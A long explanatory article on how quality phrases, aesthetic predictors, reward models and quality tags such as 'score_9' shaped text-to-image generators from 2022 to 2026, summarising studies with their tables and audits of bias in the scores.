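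Next they kept the wording fixed and changed the random seed. This did make a significant difference, and they recommended trying three to nine seeds before judging a prompt. Their result casts some doubt on phrases found by casual trial. If someone adds "octane render" and the seed changes at the same time, they can't tell whether the phrase or the seed improved the picture.

A third experiment saved each picture at ten points during 1,000 rounds of adjustment. The extra rounds are meant to make the picture match the prompt more closely, as measured by CLIP. But the annotators tended to prefer pictures from the first 500 rounds, possibly because later ones had exaggerated contrasts. A better CLIP score therefore didn't guarantee a picture that people liked more, which matters for the automated searches that later relied on CLIP scores.

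The fourth experiment covered all 51 styles, including "unreal engine". Annotators rated how well each picture represented its style from 1 to 5. Styles from before the modern period averaged 3.11, modern ones 2.83 and digital ones 2.41. These ratings measured faithfulness to a style, not beauty, so they aren't evidence that "unreal engine" makes pictures worse. Most prompts with "unreal engine" produced textured rocks and grass like those in game landscapes, whatever the subject was. In the last experiment, which crossed 51 subjects with 31 styles, concrete subjects such as oceans and houses came out better than abstract ones such as progress.

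### Measuring one phrase at a time

Mo, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each of five quality phrases improves a picture, which none of the experiments above did. Their results are in *The Supplementary Materials for Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation*, published with a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. They added each phrase to short prompts from Lexica and scored the resulting pictures in two ways. The aesthetic score comes from an aesthetic predictor, a model that estimates how attractive people would find a picture. The agreement score uses CLIP to measure how well the picture still fits the short prompt.

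| Prompt | Aesthetic score | Change | Agreement with the short prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt alone | 5.58 | | 0.28 | |
| + "artstation" | 5.83 | +0.25 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| + "digital painting" | 5.79 | +0.21 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| + "concept art" | 5.68 | +0.10 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| + "highly detailed" | 5.64 | +0.06 | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| + "sharp focus" | 5.60 | +0.02 | 0.28 | 0 |

"Artstation" raised the aesthetic score most, but it was the only phrase that reduced agreement, so the pictures matched the user's request slightly less well. "Digital painting" raised the aesthetic score by more than four fifths as much and also increased agreement, although it names only a medium and doesn't describe quality. "Highly detailed" and "sharp focus" do describe how well a picture is made, but they barely changed the aesthetic score.

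The simplest explanation is that the predictor treats a certain style as quality and gives it higher scores, so that naming the style is enough to earn most of the score. Agreement may have risen with "digital painting" because Lexica's users often asked for fantasy and science fiction subjects. These appear on the web mostly as digital art, so CLIP may associate the words for them with painted images. On prompts for a passport photo or a kitchen plan, the same phrase might well do harm. The table gives no margins of error, and the smallest differences could be chance.

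### Searching for the best phrases

Researchers also tried to automate users' trial-and-error search for phrases. In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) used a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters good solutions to look for better ones. Each candidate was a set of up to 15 keywords, chosen from the 100 most popular on Stable Diffusion's chat server.

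The search began with two sets, one of them empty and the other made up of the 15 most popular keywords. For each new set, Stable Diffusion made four pictures for each of 60 plain descriptions of portraits, landscapes, buildings, interiors, animals and other subjects. Crowd workers saw a description with two groups of four pictures and chose the more attractive group, without knowing the keywords. A statistical model turned their choices into a ranking by giving each set a strength s, so that the chance of set A beating set B is

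s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The algorithm then made the next candidate by taking the two sets with the best average rank, swapping a random stretch of switches between them, and flipping each switch with a probability of 1%. The search stopped after 56 sets. In an earlier version of the paper, Pavlichenko, Zhdanov and Ustalov report that 12,724 workers made 597,830 comparisons.

Prompts without keywords had an average rank of 3.5, where the best possible was 56. The 15 most popular keywords scored 14.25, and the best set scored 43.6. On 12 descriptions that the search hadn't used, the same three scored 5.42, 12.5 and 38. The popular keywords helped, but much less than the best set. That set had 13 keywords, including "cinematic", "dramatic lighting", "octane render" and "trending on artstation". It contained no artist's name, although Rutkowski's was among the 100.

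Pavlichenko and Ustalov also estimated which keywords most influenced a set's rank. The top one was "colorful background", which simply describes something visible. They warned that 56 attempts cover very few of the possible combinations, so a better set probably exists.

The other well-known search used a program instead of a crowd. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), Hao, Chi and colleagues built Promptist, a small version of GPT-2 that rewrites a user's prompt before Stable Diffusion receives it. They first collected 90,000 prompts that people had shared on Lexica and made simplified versions of each, for example by cutting off the keywords. They then trained Promptist on these pairs to turn a plain prompt into one that looked like an experienced user's.

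In the second stage it learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Promptist wrote a new version of a prompt, Stable Diffusion made three pictures from it, and two automatic scores set the reward:

reward = (A_new − A_old) + min(20r − 5.6, 0)

A_new and A_old are the aesthetic scores of pictures from the new prompt and the original one, and r is the CLIP similarity between the new pictures and the user's original words. The second term is zero when r is 0.28 or more and a penalty when r is lower, for example 0.4 when r is 0.26. A further penalty kept Promptist close to what it had learned in the first stage.

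The plain versions of a set of real users' prompts had an average aesthetic score of 5.47 and an agreement of 0.28. The users' own keywords raised the aesthetic score to 5.87 but lowered agreement to 0.26, so by this formula the gain and the penalty roughly cancel out. Promptist reached an aesthetic score of 6.26 with the same agreement, a net gain of about 0.4 over the plain versions.

Promptist added familiar phrases. "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" gained "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". "The roof is wet from the rain" gained "digital painting", "artstation", "concept art" and several more, which turned a plain description into a request for fantasy illustration. All four examples in Hao and colleagues' main comparison contain "artstation". If Mo and colleagues' averages applied here, adding that word alone would lower the reward, since its gain of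 0.25 is smaller than the penalty of 0.4. Promptist may have kept adding it because it works better in combination with other phrases, or because the first stage had trained it to.

### A judge with the same taste

Promptist's success is partly circular. Its examples came from people who already believed in these phrases, and the penalty for straying kept its prompts close to those examples. Its aesthetic predictor was a simple formula, fitted to human ratings, that turned CLIP's numerical summary of a picture into a score. CLIP also supplied the agreement score, and Stable Diffusion used part of CLIP to interpret the prompt. CLIP's associations thus affected what "artstation" did to the picture and both of its scores. Stable Diffusion had also learned from LAION Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures selected partly by another aesthetic predictor.

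A search of this kind can find words that raise the predictor's score without producing pictures that people prefer, so Hao and colleagues asked three annotators to compare pictures. The annotators generally preferred Promptist's results to those from the plain prompts and, by a smaller margin, to those from hand-written keywords. The improvement was evidently not limited to the predictor's score, though three annotators are a small sample. Hao and colleagues also noticed that the Lexica prompts pushed the results towards artwork and away from realistic photographs, since most of those prompts named an artist.

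Later systems scored pictures differently. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) used PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures users prefer, based on more than 500,000 prompts with pictures and users' choices between them. Those choices reflect what users want better than ratings of older pictures do, but PickScore is also built on CLIP, and people who use image generators may already like the look of generated pictures. *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) combined PickScore with an aesthetic score and CLIP agreement. The words its method added most often still included "artstation", "digital painting" and "highly detailed".

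Pavlichenko and Ustalov avoided most of this circularity by having people judge every comparison. But they still took their keywords from the community, so their search could only recombine phrases that users had already found.

### House style or merit

These results have two possible explanations. The phrase "trending on ArtStation" may steer the generator towards ArtStation's house style, and people who like that style call the result better. Or the model may have learned general qualities from the pictures people admired, such as sound composition and convincing light, which the phrase brings out in any kind of picture.

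The side effects support the first reading. If a phrase brings in a whole family of pictures, we would expect the cyan and purple of the temple, the rocks and grass under "unreal engine", and the drop in agreement in Mo and colleagues' table. Artists' names work the same way. Witteveen and Andrews found that a name could change a portrait's medium, its colours and often the apparent race of the person in it, all of which are unrelated to how well the artist paints.

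Two examples from Mo and colleagues also suggest that "trending on Artstation" does not stand for merit in general. When a prompt for a glass container of food included "DSLR", a type of camera, their method added "F/22", "50mm" and "no blur". When the same prompt included "3D blender", after a modelling program, it added "Octane Render" and "trending on Artstation". If the ArtStation phrase stood for general merit, it should have been worth adding to the photograph too. But these examples are hand-picked, and the method may simply have copied which words tend to appear together in users' prompts.

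The best evidence for the second reading comes from the genetic search, where crowd workers who didn't know the keywords preferred pictures made with them. This preference held for new descriptions and across subjects that included animals and interiors, which aren't ArtStation's speciality. But people who like saturated colour and dramatic lighting would have made the same choices, and the leading role of "colorful background" suggests that many of the workers chose on that basis. The winning set also combined the ArtStation phrase with 12 others, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to that phrase.

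A cleaner test would compare "artstation" with "trending on artstation". Both bring the site's style, but only the longer phrase refers to popularity, so any difference between them would show what the model had learned from approval. Mo and colleagues measured only "artstation", which raised the aesthetic score more than any other phrase they tried. The genetic search had both phrases in its pool, and its best set kept only the longer one. That is weak evidence that "trending" helps, but with 56 attempts it could easily be luck. Most of the measured benefit seems to be a change of medium, colour and finish. Some of it may be better picture-making, but these studies can't separate the two.

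### Why newer models need the phrases less

The ArtStation phrases went out of fashion quickly. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts from the image service Midjourney from mid-2022 with prompts from October and November 2023. In 2022 "artstation" was the fourth most common phrase and "trending on artstation" the eighth. By 2023 neither was in the top ten, and the average prompt was a third shorter. Rutkowski's name appeared in 9.6% of the Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022 that named anyone. In the 2023 Midjourney prompts, the most popular name was the film director Wes Anderson's, at 0.5%.

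McCormack and colleagues think that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended the ArtStation phrases, that early versions needed them to make good pictures, and that newer versions don't. They inferred this from what people typed and did not test the phrases on newer models. The users had also changed. The Midjourney sample grew from about 1,700 people to more than 34,000, most of them casual users, and newcomers rarely know such phrases. People still asked for quality in 2023, when "8k", "cinematic" and "photorealistic" were among the four most common phrases.

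Changes in training give good reason to expect these phrases to matter less. For example, developers began to replace web captions with captions written by another model, and OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, released in 2023, mostly on such captions. A captioning model describes the picture, usually without information about which site it came from or how many people liked it. Site names and prizes therefore largely disappear from the captions, and phrases that rely on them lose most of their effect. Detailed captions also describe lighting, medium and colours in ordinary words, so a user who wants purple light and visible brushstrokes can ask for those directly, without a phrase that may also add fantasy monks.

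Preference tuning, a form of post-training, changes a generator's default look. Developers collect people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt and train the generator to produce more pictures like the ones people chose. The tuned generator gives every user something like the look that once required a phrase, much as filtering the training data would. Asking for that look then adds little, and a user who prefers a plainer picture may have to ask for one.

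Software now also does some of the prompt writing. Like Promptist, *RePrompt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites prompts, but its model first generates reasoning about the request. Users of such a rewriter can benefit from quality phrases without knowing they exist.

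## Aesthetic scores and whose taste they record, 2022 to 2026

Quality phrases shaped Stable Diffusion's pictures, but so did an aesthetic predictor, which had already chosen many of the images that the model learned from. The predictor came from LAION, a non-profit publisher of open training data founded in 2021 by the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann. The predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

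The predictor doesn't work on the picture directly. CLIP first turns the picture into a list of several hundred numbers, f₁ to fₙ, that summarise its content and style. The predictor then computes

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that bring the scores closest to people's ratings. Because the score is a weighted sum, the same change in one of CLIP's numbers changes the score by the same amount in every picture. If one of those numbers rises with blur, the formula can't favor blur in a photo of a racing car and penalize it in a passport photo unless CLIP's other numbers already capture the combination of blur and subject.

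Schuhmann also tried more complicated formulas, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the simple one because its ranking of web pictures looked best "in our subjective view". LAION then applied it to 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions and published collections with different minimum scores:

| Minimum score | Pictures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
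| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 went through 431,000 training steps without an aesthetic filter, then 740,000 on pictures that scored above 5. Low-scoring pictures therefore had some influence, but the later and longer part of the training used roughly the top quarter of pictures by score.

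The model never received the score as an input. Like karma for GPT-2, the score affected the default output, but users couldn't ask for a higher score. LAION's page for an earlier version of the collection had invited developers to use the scores for "filtering (or conditioning!)", and conditioning would have given the model the scores.

### What passed the filter

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, January 2026) audited the predictor. It divided the collection of 1.2 billion pictures at a score of 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality" in research, and compared the two groups. Shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts supplied much of the collection, but sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px, were much more prominent among the pictures scoring above 6.5.

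To see which people the filter favoured, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words describing identity and calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word with a high score:

PMI = log [ p(word and high score) / (p(word) × p(high score)) ]

A value of 0 means the word appears in the captions of high-scoring pictures as often as chance predicts. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of any term and appeared in 15,706 of these captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than chance predicts. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Pictures whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists scored high more often than chance predicts, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims did so less often.

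Captions are only a rough guide to what a picture shows. Asian and African people did better on this measure than Europeans, and Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because people rarely mention whiteness in a caption. The search for "white" would also have counted white dresses and white walls. Every picture in the collection had already scored at least 4.5, so the comparison can't show who was removed by that first cut.

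The audit also scored 249,351 pictures from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 got 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
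| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this pattern as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by Western taste. They also acknowledge that the predictor may just favour flat pictures over photographs of objects, and the table strongly supports that explanation. European sculpture and furniture scored almost exactly the same as art from Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art came last. The two explanations can't be separated using the museum's data, because its non-Western departments hold so many objects. For someone training a generator, the effect is much the same either way. At Stable Diffusion's threshold of 5, more than half the pictures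 would pass in only four of the museum's 19 departments, and none of those four is devoted to non-Western art.

A third collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, avoids the problem with objects because it consists mainly of modern Western art. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that reached 6.5. Of the 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city streets, 376 reached that score. One of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's did. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94, so about half of them would have fallen below even the lower threshold for Stable Diffusion.

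Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty, but "photorealism" seems too narrow. Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than realist ones, and Hokusai's prints, which also scored highly, don't look like photographs. The high-scoring works all show a recognisable scene or person in a fairly conventional way.

### Who gave the ratings

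The same team traced the predictor's training data through code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video that they found in LAION's chat server. The ratings came from three places:

| Collection | Pictures | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
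| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1 |

The contest site was in English, and its ratings date from 2002 to 2012, when no more than about a third of the world's population used the internet. Taylor and colleagues infer that the voters were mostly Western photographers. SAC's pictures came from an image generator, and its 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, they probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Nobody surveyed any of these groups, so their nationalities are informed guesses.

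Combining the collections also changed what the scores meant. Contest voters judged a photograph against others on the same theme, and contests on unhappy themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. When the ratings were combined, a good photograph of something frightening therefore tended to rank below an equally good one on a happier theme. AVA also included the full spread of votes, because pictures that divided the voters were often the unconventional ones. Schuhmann's training used only the average, which can't distinguish a picture that everyone finds ordinary from one that half the voters love.

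This history makes the predictor's leanings unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that the raters caused them. CLIP's associations could have contributed, and Taylor and colleagues did not fit the same formula to other people's ratings. They also examined which pictures the filter selected, not how that selection affected the images Stable Diffusion generated.

### Changing one face at a time

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) seems at first to contradict them. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in photographs of 210 real faces, in three steps each way, and left the rest of each picture unchanged. Xu then compared each altered version's score with the original's, using LAION's predictor and three models trained on people's choices between pictures (PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward).

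The score from LAION's predictor fell whether Xu lightened or darkened the skin. The penalty for altering the face was 0.074 points, and the remaining tilt towards lighter skin was 0.032 points. When Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, the penalty was 0.81 times as large, and the margin of error included the possibility that the two penalties were equal. Blurring the whole picture lowered the score about six times as much as changing the skin. Xu concludes that the score responds to departures from the original photograph, and calls this a preference for fidelity.

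The label doesn't fit all four models. PickScore also penalised changes to skin and background, but it gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures. ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPSv2 barely responded to anything.

Xu's most useful result for other auditors is that an audit based only on generated faces would have reported a strong bias that real photographs don't show. On 54 faces from an image generator, LAION's score rose as the skin got darker, and picking the best-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use. On the real faces the shift was 0.2 degrees, which could be chance.

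The two audits don't conflict, because they measure different things. Taylor and colleagues compared the scores of different pictures across a huge collection, while Xu measured how editing a picture changes its score. A predictor could mark down every photograph of one group and still score each one higher unedited than edited. Xu acknowledges that the experiment can neither confirm nor contest the findings about women, LGBTQ+ people or art traditions. The title of Xu's paper is broader than the experiment supports, since skin lightness is only one of many features associated with ethnicity.

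Other evidence suggests that some of these models do have demographic preferences. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that ImageReward and HPS, the family that includes HPSv2, generally ranked pictures of White people highest. After the researchers adjusted generated pictures to raise those scores, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several such models gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The link was weakest for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste. The scores may therefore depend on what raters are asked as well as on who they are.

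### Baidu's raters against LAION's

Some developers responded to the faults of LAION's predictor by collecting new ratings. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, compares four predictors on 1,000 pictures that Baidu's annotators sorted into ten tiers. Its main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation instead measures how closely the scores themselves rise and fall together.

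| Predictor | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes (Baidu) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Baidu has an interest in this result. It built the winning predictor, chose the test pictures, recruited the annotators and used the comparison to present its new image generator. The annotators had backgrounds in art, design and photography, many of them at Chinese art schools, and had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement to take part. They saw two pictures at a time and chose the more pleasing one, and a tournament matched pictures with similar records until a ranking emerged. Comparing pairs avoids a known problem with ratings from 1 to 10, where people's standards drift as they work. But Baidu also trained its predictor on ratings it had collected, so the test partly measures whether the predictor learned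 the taste Baidu had selected for.

Baidu built its predictor by training ArtiMuse further on Baidu's own ratings, which raised the score from 0.43 to 0.74. The underlying model stayed the same, so most of that gain presumably came from the new ratings and the wider range of pictures they covered. LAION's 0.29 likewise shows only that its predictor agrees poorly with these annotators about these pictures.

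Aesthetic scores can agree with people much more closely on an easier question, such as whether a picture has visibly deteriorated. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) followed pictures from several countries through repeated AI editing and found a correlation of 0.78 between an aesthetic score and people's quality ratings. Both fell as the pictures deteriorated, but the score often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when people's ratings had dropped to 1.0, apparently because people also objected to the loss of cultural detail.

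Baidu's report also conflicts with the audit on what LAION's predictor favours. According to Baidu, the predictor scores anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated pictures too highly, which is hard to reconcile with a measure of photorealism. Baidu illustrates this with only a handful of chosen pictures, but a predictor might well behave that way if a third of its training data came from AI-generated pictures.

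Aesthetic scores remain part of training in 2026. Baidu sorted its pictures into 10,000 categories and showed the model the higher-scoring pictures in each category more often. This protects unusual subjects better than a single threshold for all pictures, although categories with higher overall scores still received more weight.

### When the user wants an ugly picture

Developers can also use scores in training after the filtering is done. A reward model scores a generator's output as a stand-in for human judgement, and developers adjust the generator to earn higher scores. In the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes trouble whenever a user asks for something that most people find unattractive. They accept that an average preference exists as a statistical fact, but object to a generator following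 it when the prompt asks for something else.

HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, collected preferences from annotators whose choices agreed at least 80% of the time with those of professional artists. Its developers trained it only on pairs of pictures with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. This produces clean data but discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. Guo and colleagues add, without measuring the effect, that users may gradually adapt their taste to what the tool produces, which they call "reversed alignment".

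For their main test, they took 300 ordinary picture captions and used a language model to rewrite each one to request features that count as bad under rating guidelines, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or gloomy emotion. Image generators made one picture from each version. Reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and the correct result was a higher score for the picture that fitted it better. A large language model determined which picture that was, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

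| Model | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| BLIP | 97% |

CLIP and BLIP, a similar model, had no training on preferences, so the prompts were evidently not too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance. But PickScore did as well as GPT-5, which Guo and colleagues included for comparison, so the fault varies widely between models.

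HPSv3 also did poorly on unhappy faces. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it chose the angry version of a picture over the happy one 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. Guo and colleagues then took 2,928 contest photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure from AVA, the collection behind LAION's predictor. When the prompt asked for exactly those effects, HPSv3 scored a clean generated picture 5.9 points higher on average than the real photograph. Its scores run roughly from 0 to 15, and Munch's *The Scream* received 5.23.

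Generators trained on such scores showed the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of Flux trained further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture fitted the prompt no better than the one it had made from the ordinary caption. The evidence that preference training always does this is weaker. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made prettier pictures than the original but was not significantly worse at following the unusual prompts. Google's Nano Banana followed them very well and also makes attractive pictures.

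The case for a shared default is that most prompts leave most details open. Someone who types "a stone temple" hasn't specified the lighting, so the generator must choose it. Choosing what most people like will disappoint the fewest, and few people want the motion blur or murky colours in Guo and colleagues' prompts. Their test can't show how common such requests are, because they wrote the prompts to be unusual. They concede that a generator may reasonably follow general preferences by default, provided that explicit requests override them, which resolves much of the dispute. A default look is easy to defend when users can turn it off, but DanceFlux's users often couldn't. It is still fair to ask whose preferences count as general, since contest photographers, AI hobbyists and screened annotators set these defaults.

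### A label that measures what it names

A picture's width in pixels doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In 2023 Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, used picture size as a label when it trained a new generator called SDXL. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) explain in *SDXL* that image generators train on pictures of a fixed size. Developers had either discarded small pictures or enlarged them, and the enlarged pictures taught the model to produce blurry output. A minimum of 256 pixels per side would have excluded 39% of SDXL's training pictures. Podell and colleagues kept them all and gave the model each picture's original height and width as two extra numbers.

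A user can set the same two numbers when making a picture. The output file stays the same size, but high values steer the model toward the sharpness of pictures that were large to begin with. In one of Podell and colleagues' demonstrations, the prompt describes a panda as a mad scientist and ends with "artstation", and the detail improves as the numbers rise.

They tested the label by training three models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, at 512 by 512 pixels. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier easily recognises what each picture shows and the set covers many subjects.

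| Training data | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures discarded (70,000 left) | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All pictures, no size label | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All pictures with the size label | 36.53 | 215.34 |

Keeping the small pictures produced nearly all of the rise in the Inception Score and a little over half of the improvement in FID. The size label produced the rest of both gains, probably by letting the model learn the blur of enlarged pictures separately from everything else. This fits the earlier results on text, where discarding weak examples often did more harm than good. The effect of the size setting was harder to see in the finished SDXL because a final round of training had reduced it.

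Small pictures on the web differ from large ones in content as well as sharpness, and a model trained with size labels can learn both differences. *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models* (Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a model trained with SDXL's method, changing only the size setting could change the content of the picture. The researchers corrected this by turning the size label off during the early steps of generation, which determine what the picture will show, and phasing it in later as the model adds detail. This works because sharpness is a matter of fine detail. The same fix would be much harder to apply to an aesthetic score, since raters respond to subject and composition as well as finish.

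## Quality tags written into captions on purpose, 2022 to 2026

Makers of illustration models labelled their training pictures for quality as well as size, writing a grade into each picture's caption as a quality tag. When a user asks one of these models for a "masterpiece", the word refers to pictures the developer gave that tag.

Illustration sites supplied both the pictures and the first quality grades. Danbooru has over 8 million anime pictures, according to *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024). Its users tag each picture with its characters, scene and artist, and they also vote on the pictures. Derpibooru collects My Little Pony fan art in much the same way, and e621 collects furry art, which shows animals with human traits. Models trained on these sites accept prompts made of tags, such as "1girl, green hair, outdoors", so a grade can be added as another tag.

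The early Pony Diffusion models show the change from filtering to labelling. AstraliteHeart, the founder of PurpleSmartAI, trained the first, *pony-diffusion*, on about 80,000 pictures with a Derpibooru score above 500. For *pony-diffusion-v2* the threshold fell to 250, and the set grew to about 450,000 pictures. For both models the votes only decided which pictures went into training, and the first version's sample prompt still relied on found phrases such as "artstation" and "Unreal Engine 5". By the fourth version the votes were also used as labels that users could put in prompts. PurpleSmartAI's *pony-diffusion-v4* advises users to add "derpibooru_p_95" to the prompt, apparently meaning the 95th percentile of votes, and "derpibooru_p_low" to the negative prompt.

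A negative prompt lists what the user doesn't want. Guidance then compares the model's estimate for the main prompt with its estimate for the negative one, instead of with no prompt, and in the ideal version the output follows

p(x|bad) × [p(x|good) / p(x|bad)]ʷ

The negative prompt cancels out at w = 1, but at higher values of w it matters nearly as much as the main prompt. Developers therefore have a reason to keep bad pictures in the training data and label them, since a model can't steer away from something it has never learned.

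### NovelAI's hidden tags

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, set the pattern for many later schemes. NovelAI's *Tagging* lists six quality tags, from "best quality" through "amazing", "great", "normal" and "bad" to "worst quality". A separate set of aesthetic tags runs from "very aesthetic" to "very displeasing", and users can request the art style of a given year with tags such as "year 2014".

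Most users don't need to know any of this, because NovelAI adds quality tags to every prompt unless they switch the setting off. The added words don't appear in the prompt box. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* gives the words for each model:

| Model | Tags added by default or on offer |
|---|---|
| Anime V1 | masterpiece, best quality |
| Anime V2 | very aesthetic, best quality, absurdres |
| Anime V3 | best quality, amazing quality, very aesthetic, absurdres |
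| V4 Full | no text, best quality, very aesthetic, absurdres |
| V4.5 Full | location, very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text |
| V5 Full, "Light" set | very aesthetic, amazing quality, no text |
| V5 Full, "Standard" set | very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text |

"Absurdres" is a site tag for extremely large pictures, and "location" is a request for a visible setting. NovelAI dropped "masterpiece" after V1 and brought it back in V4.5 as an aesthetic tag, so the word may refer to quite different selections of pictures in the two versions. NovelAI doesn't explain how it assigns any of these grades.

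NovelAI warns that the added tags may push the output towards anime characters, a problem for users who want an empty landscape. The set for the V4.5 Curated model includes a negative weight on "feet". Presumably the model drew more feet than users wanted, though NovelAI doesn't say whether the quality tags caused this. The company illustrates the tags' effect with pairs of sample pictures made with the same prompt and settings. These show that the tags have an effect, but a few chosen examples can't show how large or reliable it is.

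### One person's ranking, from hand ratings to score_9

AstraliteHeart stopped using site votes as a label after the early Pony models. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, the developer's own account of the tags, explains why. People vote for what a picture shows as well as for how good it is, so sexually explicit pictures and favourite characters get extra votes. A picture's age also affects its score. Scores from different sites don't match either, since 100 votes might put a picture in the top 1% on one site and be average on another.

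The votes still helped AstraliteHeart choose a sample with a good spread of quality. The sample also needed enough pictures in each style, such as sketches, 3D pictures and semi-realistic paintings, because a ranker can't learn to judge a style without examples of it. AstraliteHeart, who jokingly claimed to be the obvious impartial judge, then rated about 20,000 pictures by hand from 1 to 5, which took weeks.

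The next step was a ranker that could extend these ratings to millions of other pictures. Like the LAION predictor, it took CLIP's numerical summary of a picture as input. But it passed those numbers through a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, so it could in principle treat the same feature differently in different kinds of picture. It output a number between 0 and 1, which AstraliteHeart converted into tags from score_0 to score_9. The caption for a top-scoring picture began "score_9, a cute pony".

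The ranker also chose the training pictures. According to AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, the sixth version used the best 2.6 million of about 10 million candidates. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6* describes these pictures as ranked by the author's personal preferences. A single rater applies a fairly consistent standard, but there are no other raters to balance out that person's quirks.

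CLIP's associations also affect the scores. AstraliteHeart reports in *Long path to V7 and beyond* that CLIP's aesthetic rankings sometimes differ from people's, and blames this for much of the odd contrast and plastic-like shading in early AI pictures. This is an experienced developer's judgement, not a measured result. AstraliteHeart did compare different rankers for V7. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* describes how several vision transformers, a newer type of image model, began to rate any picture with certain poses highly after a few rated examples happened to share those poses. Adding more ratings fixed one such case, but others appeared. The old CLIP model gave the best results, so AstraliteHeart kept it and added 10,000 more ratings, mainly to cover realistic pictures.

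### Why score_9 became a string of six tags

In the fifth version each picture had one score tag, and users who wanted the best typed "score_9". For V6, AstraliteHeart also wanted to let users ask for everything above a certain level, such as the top fifth. The captions therefore changed as follows:

| Score band | V5 caption began with | V6 caption began with |
|---|---|---|
| Best | score_9 | score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up and so on, one grade at a time, down to score_4_up |
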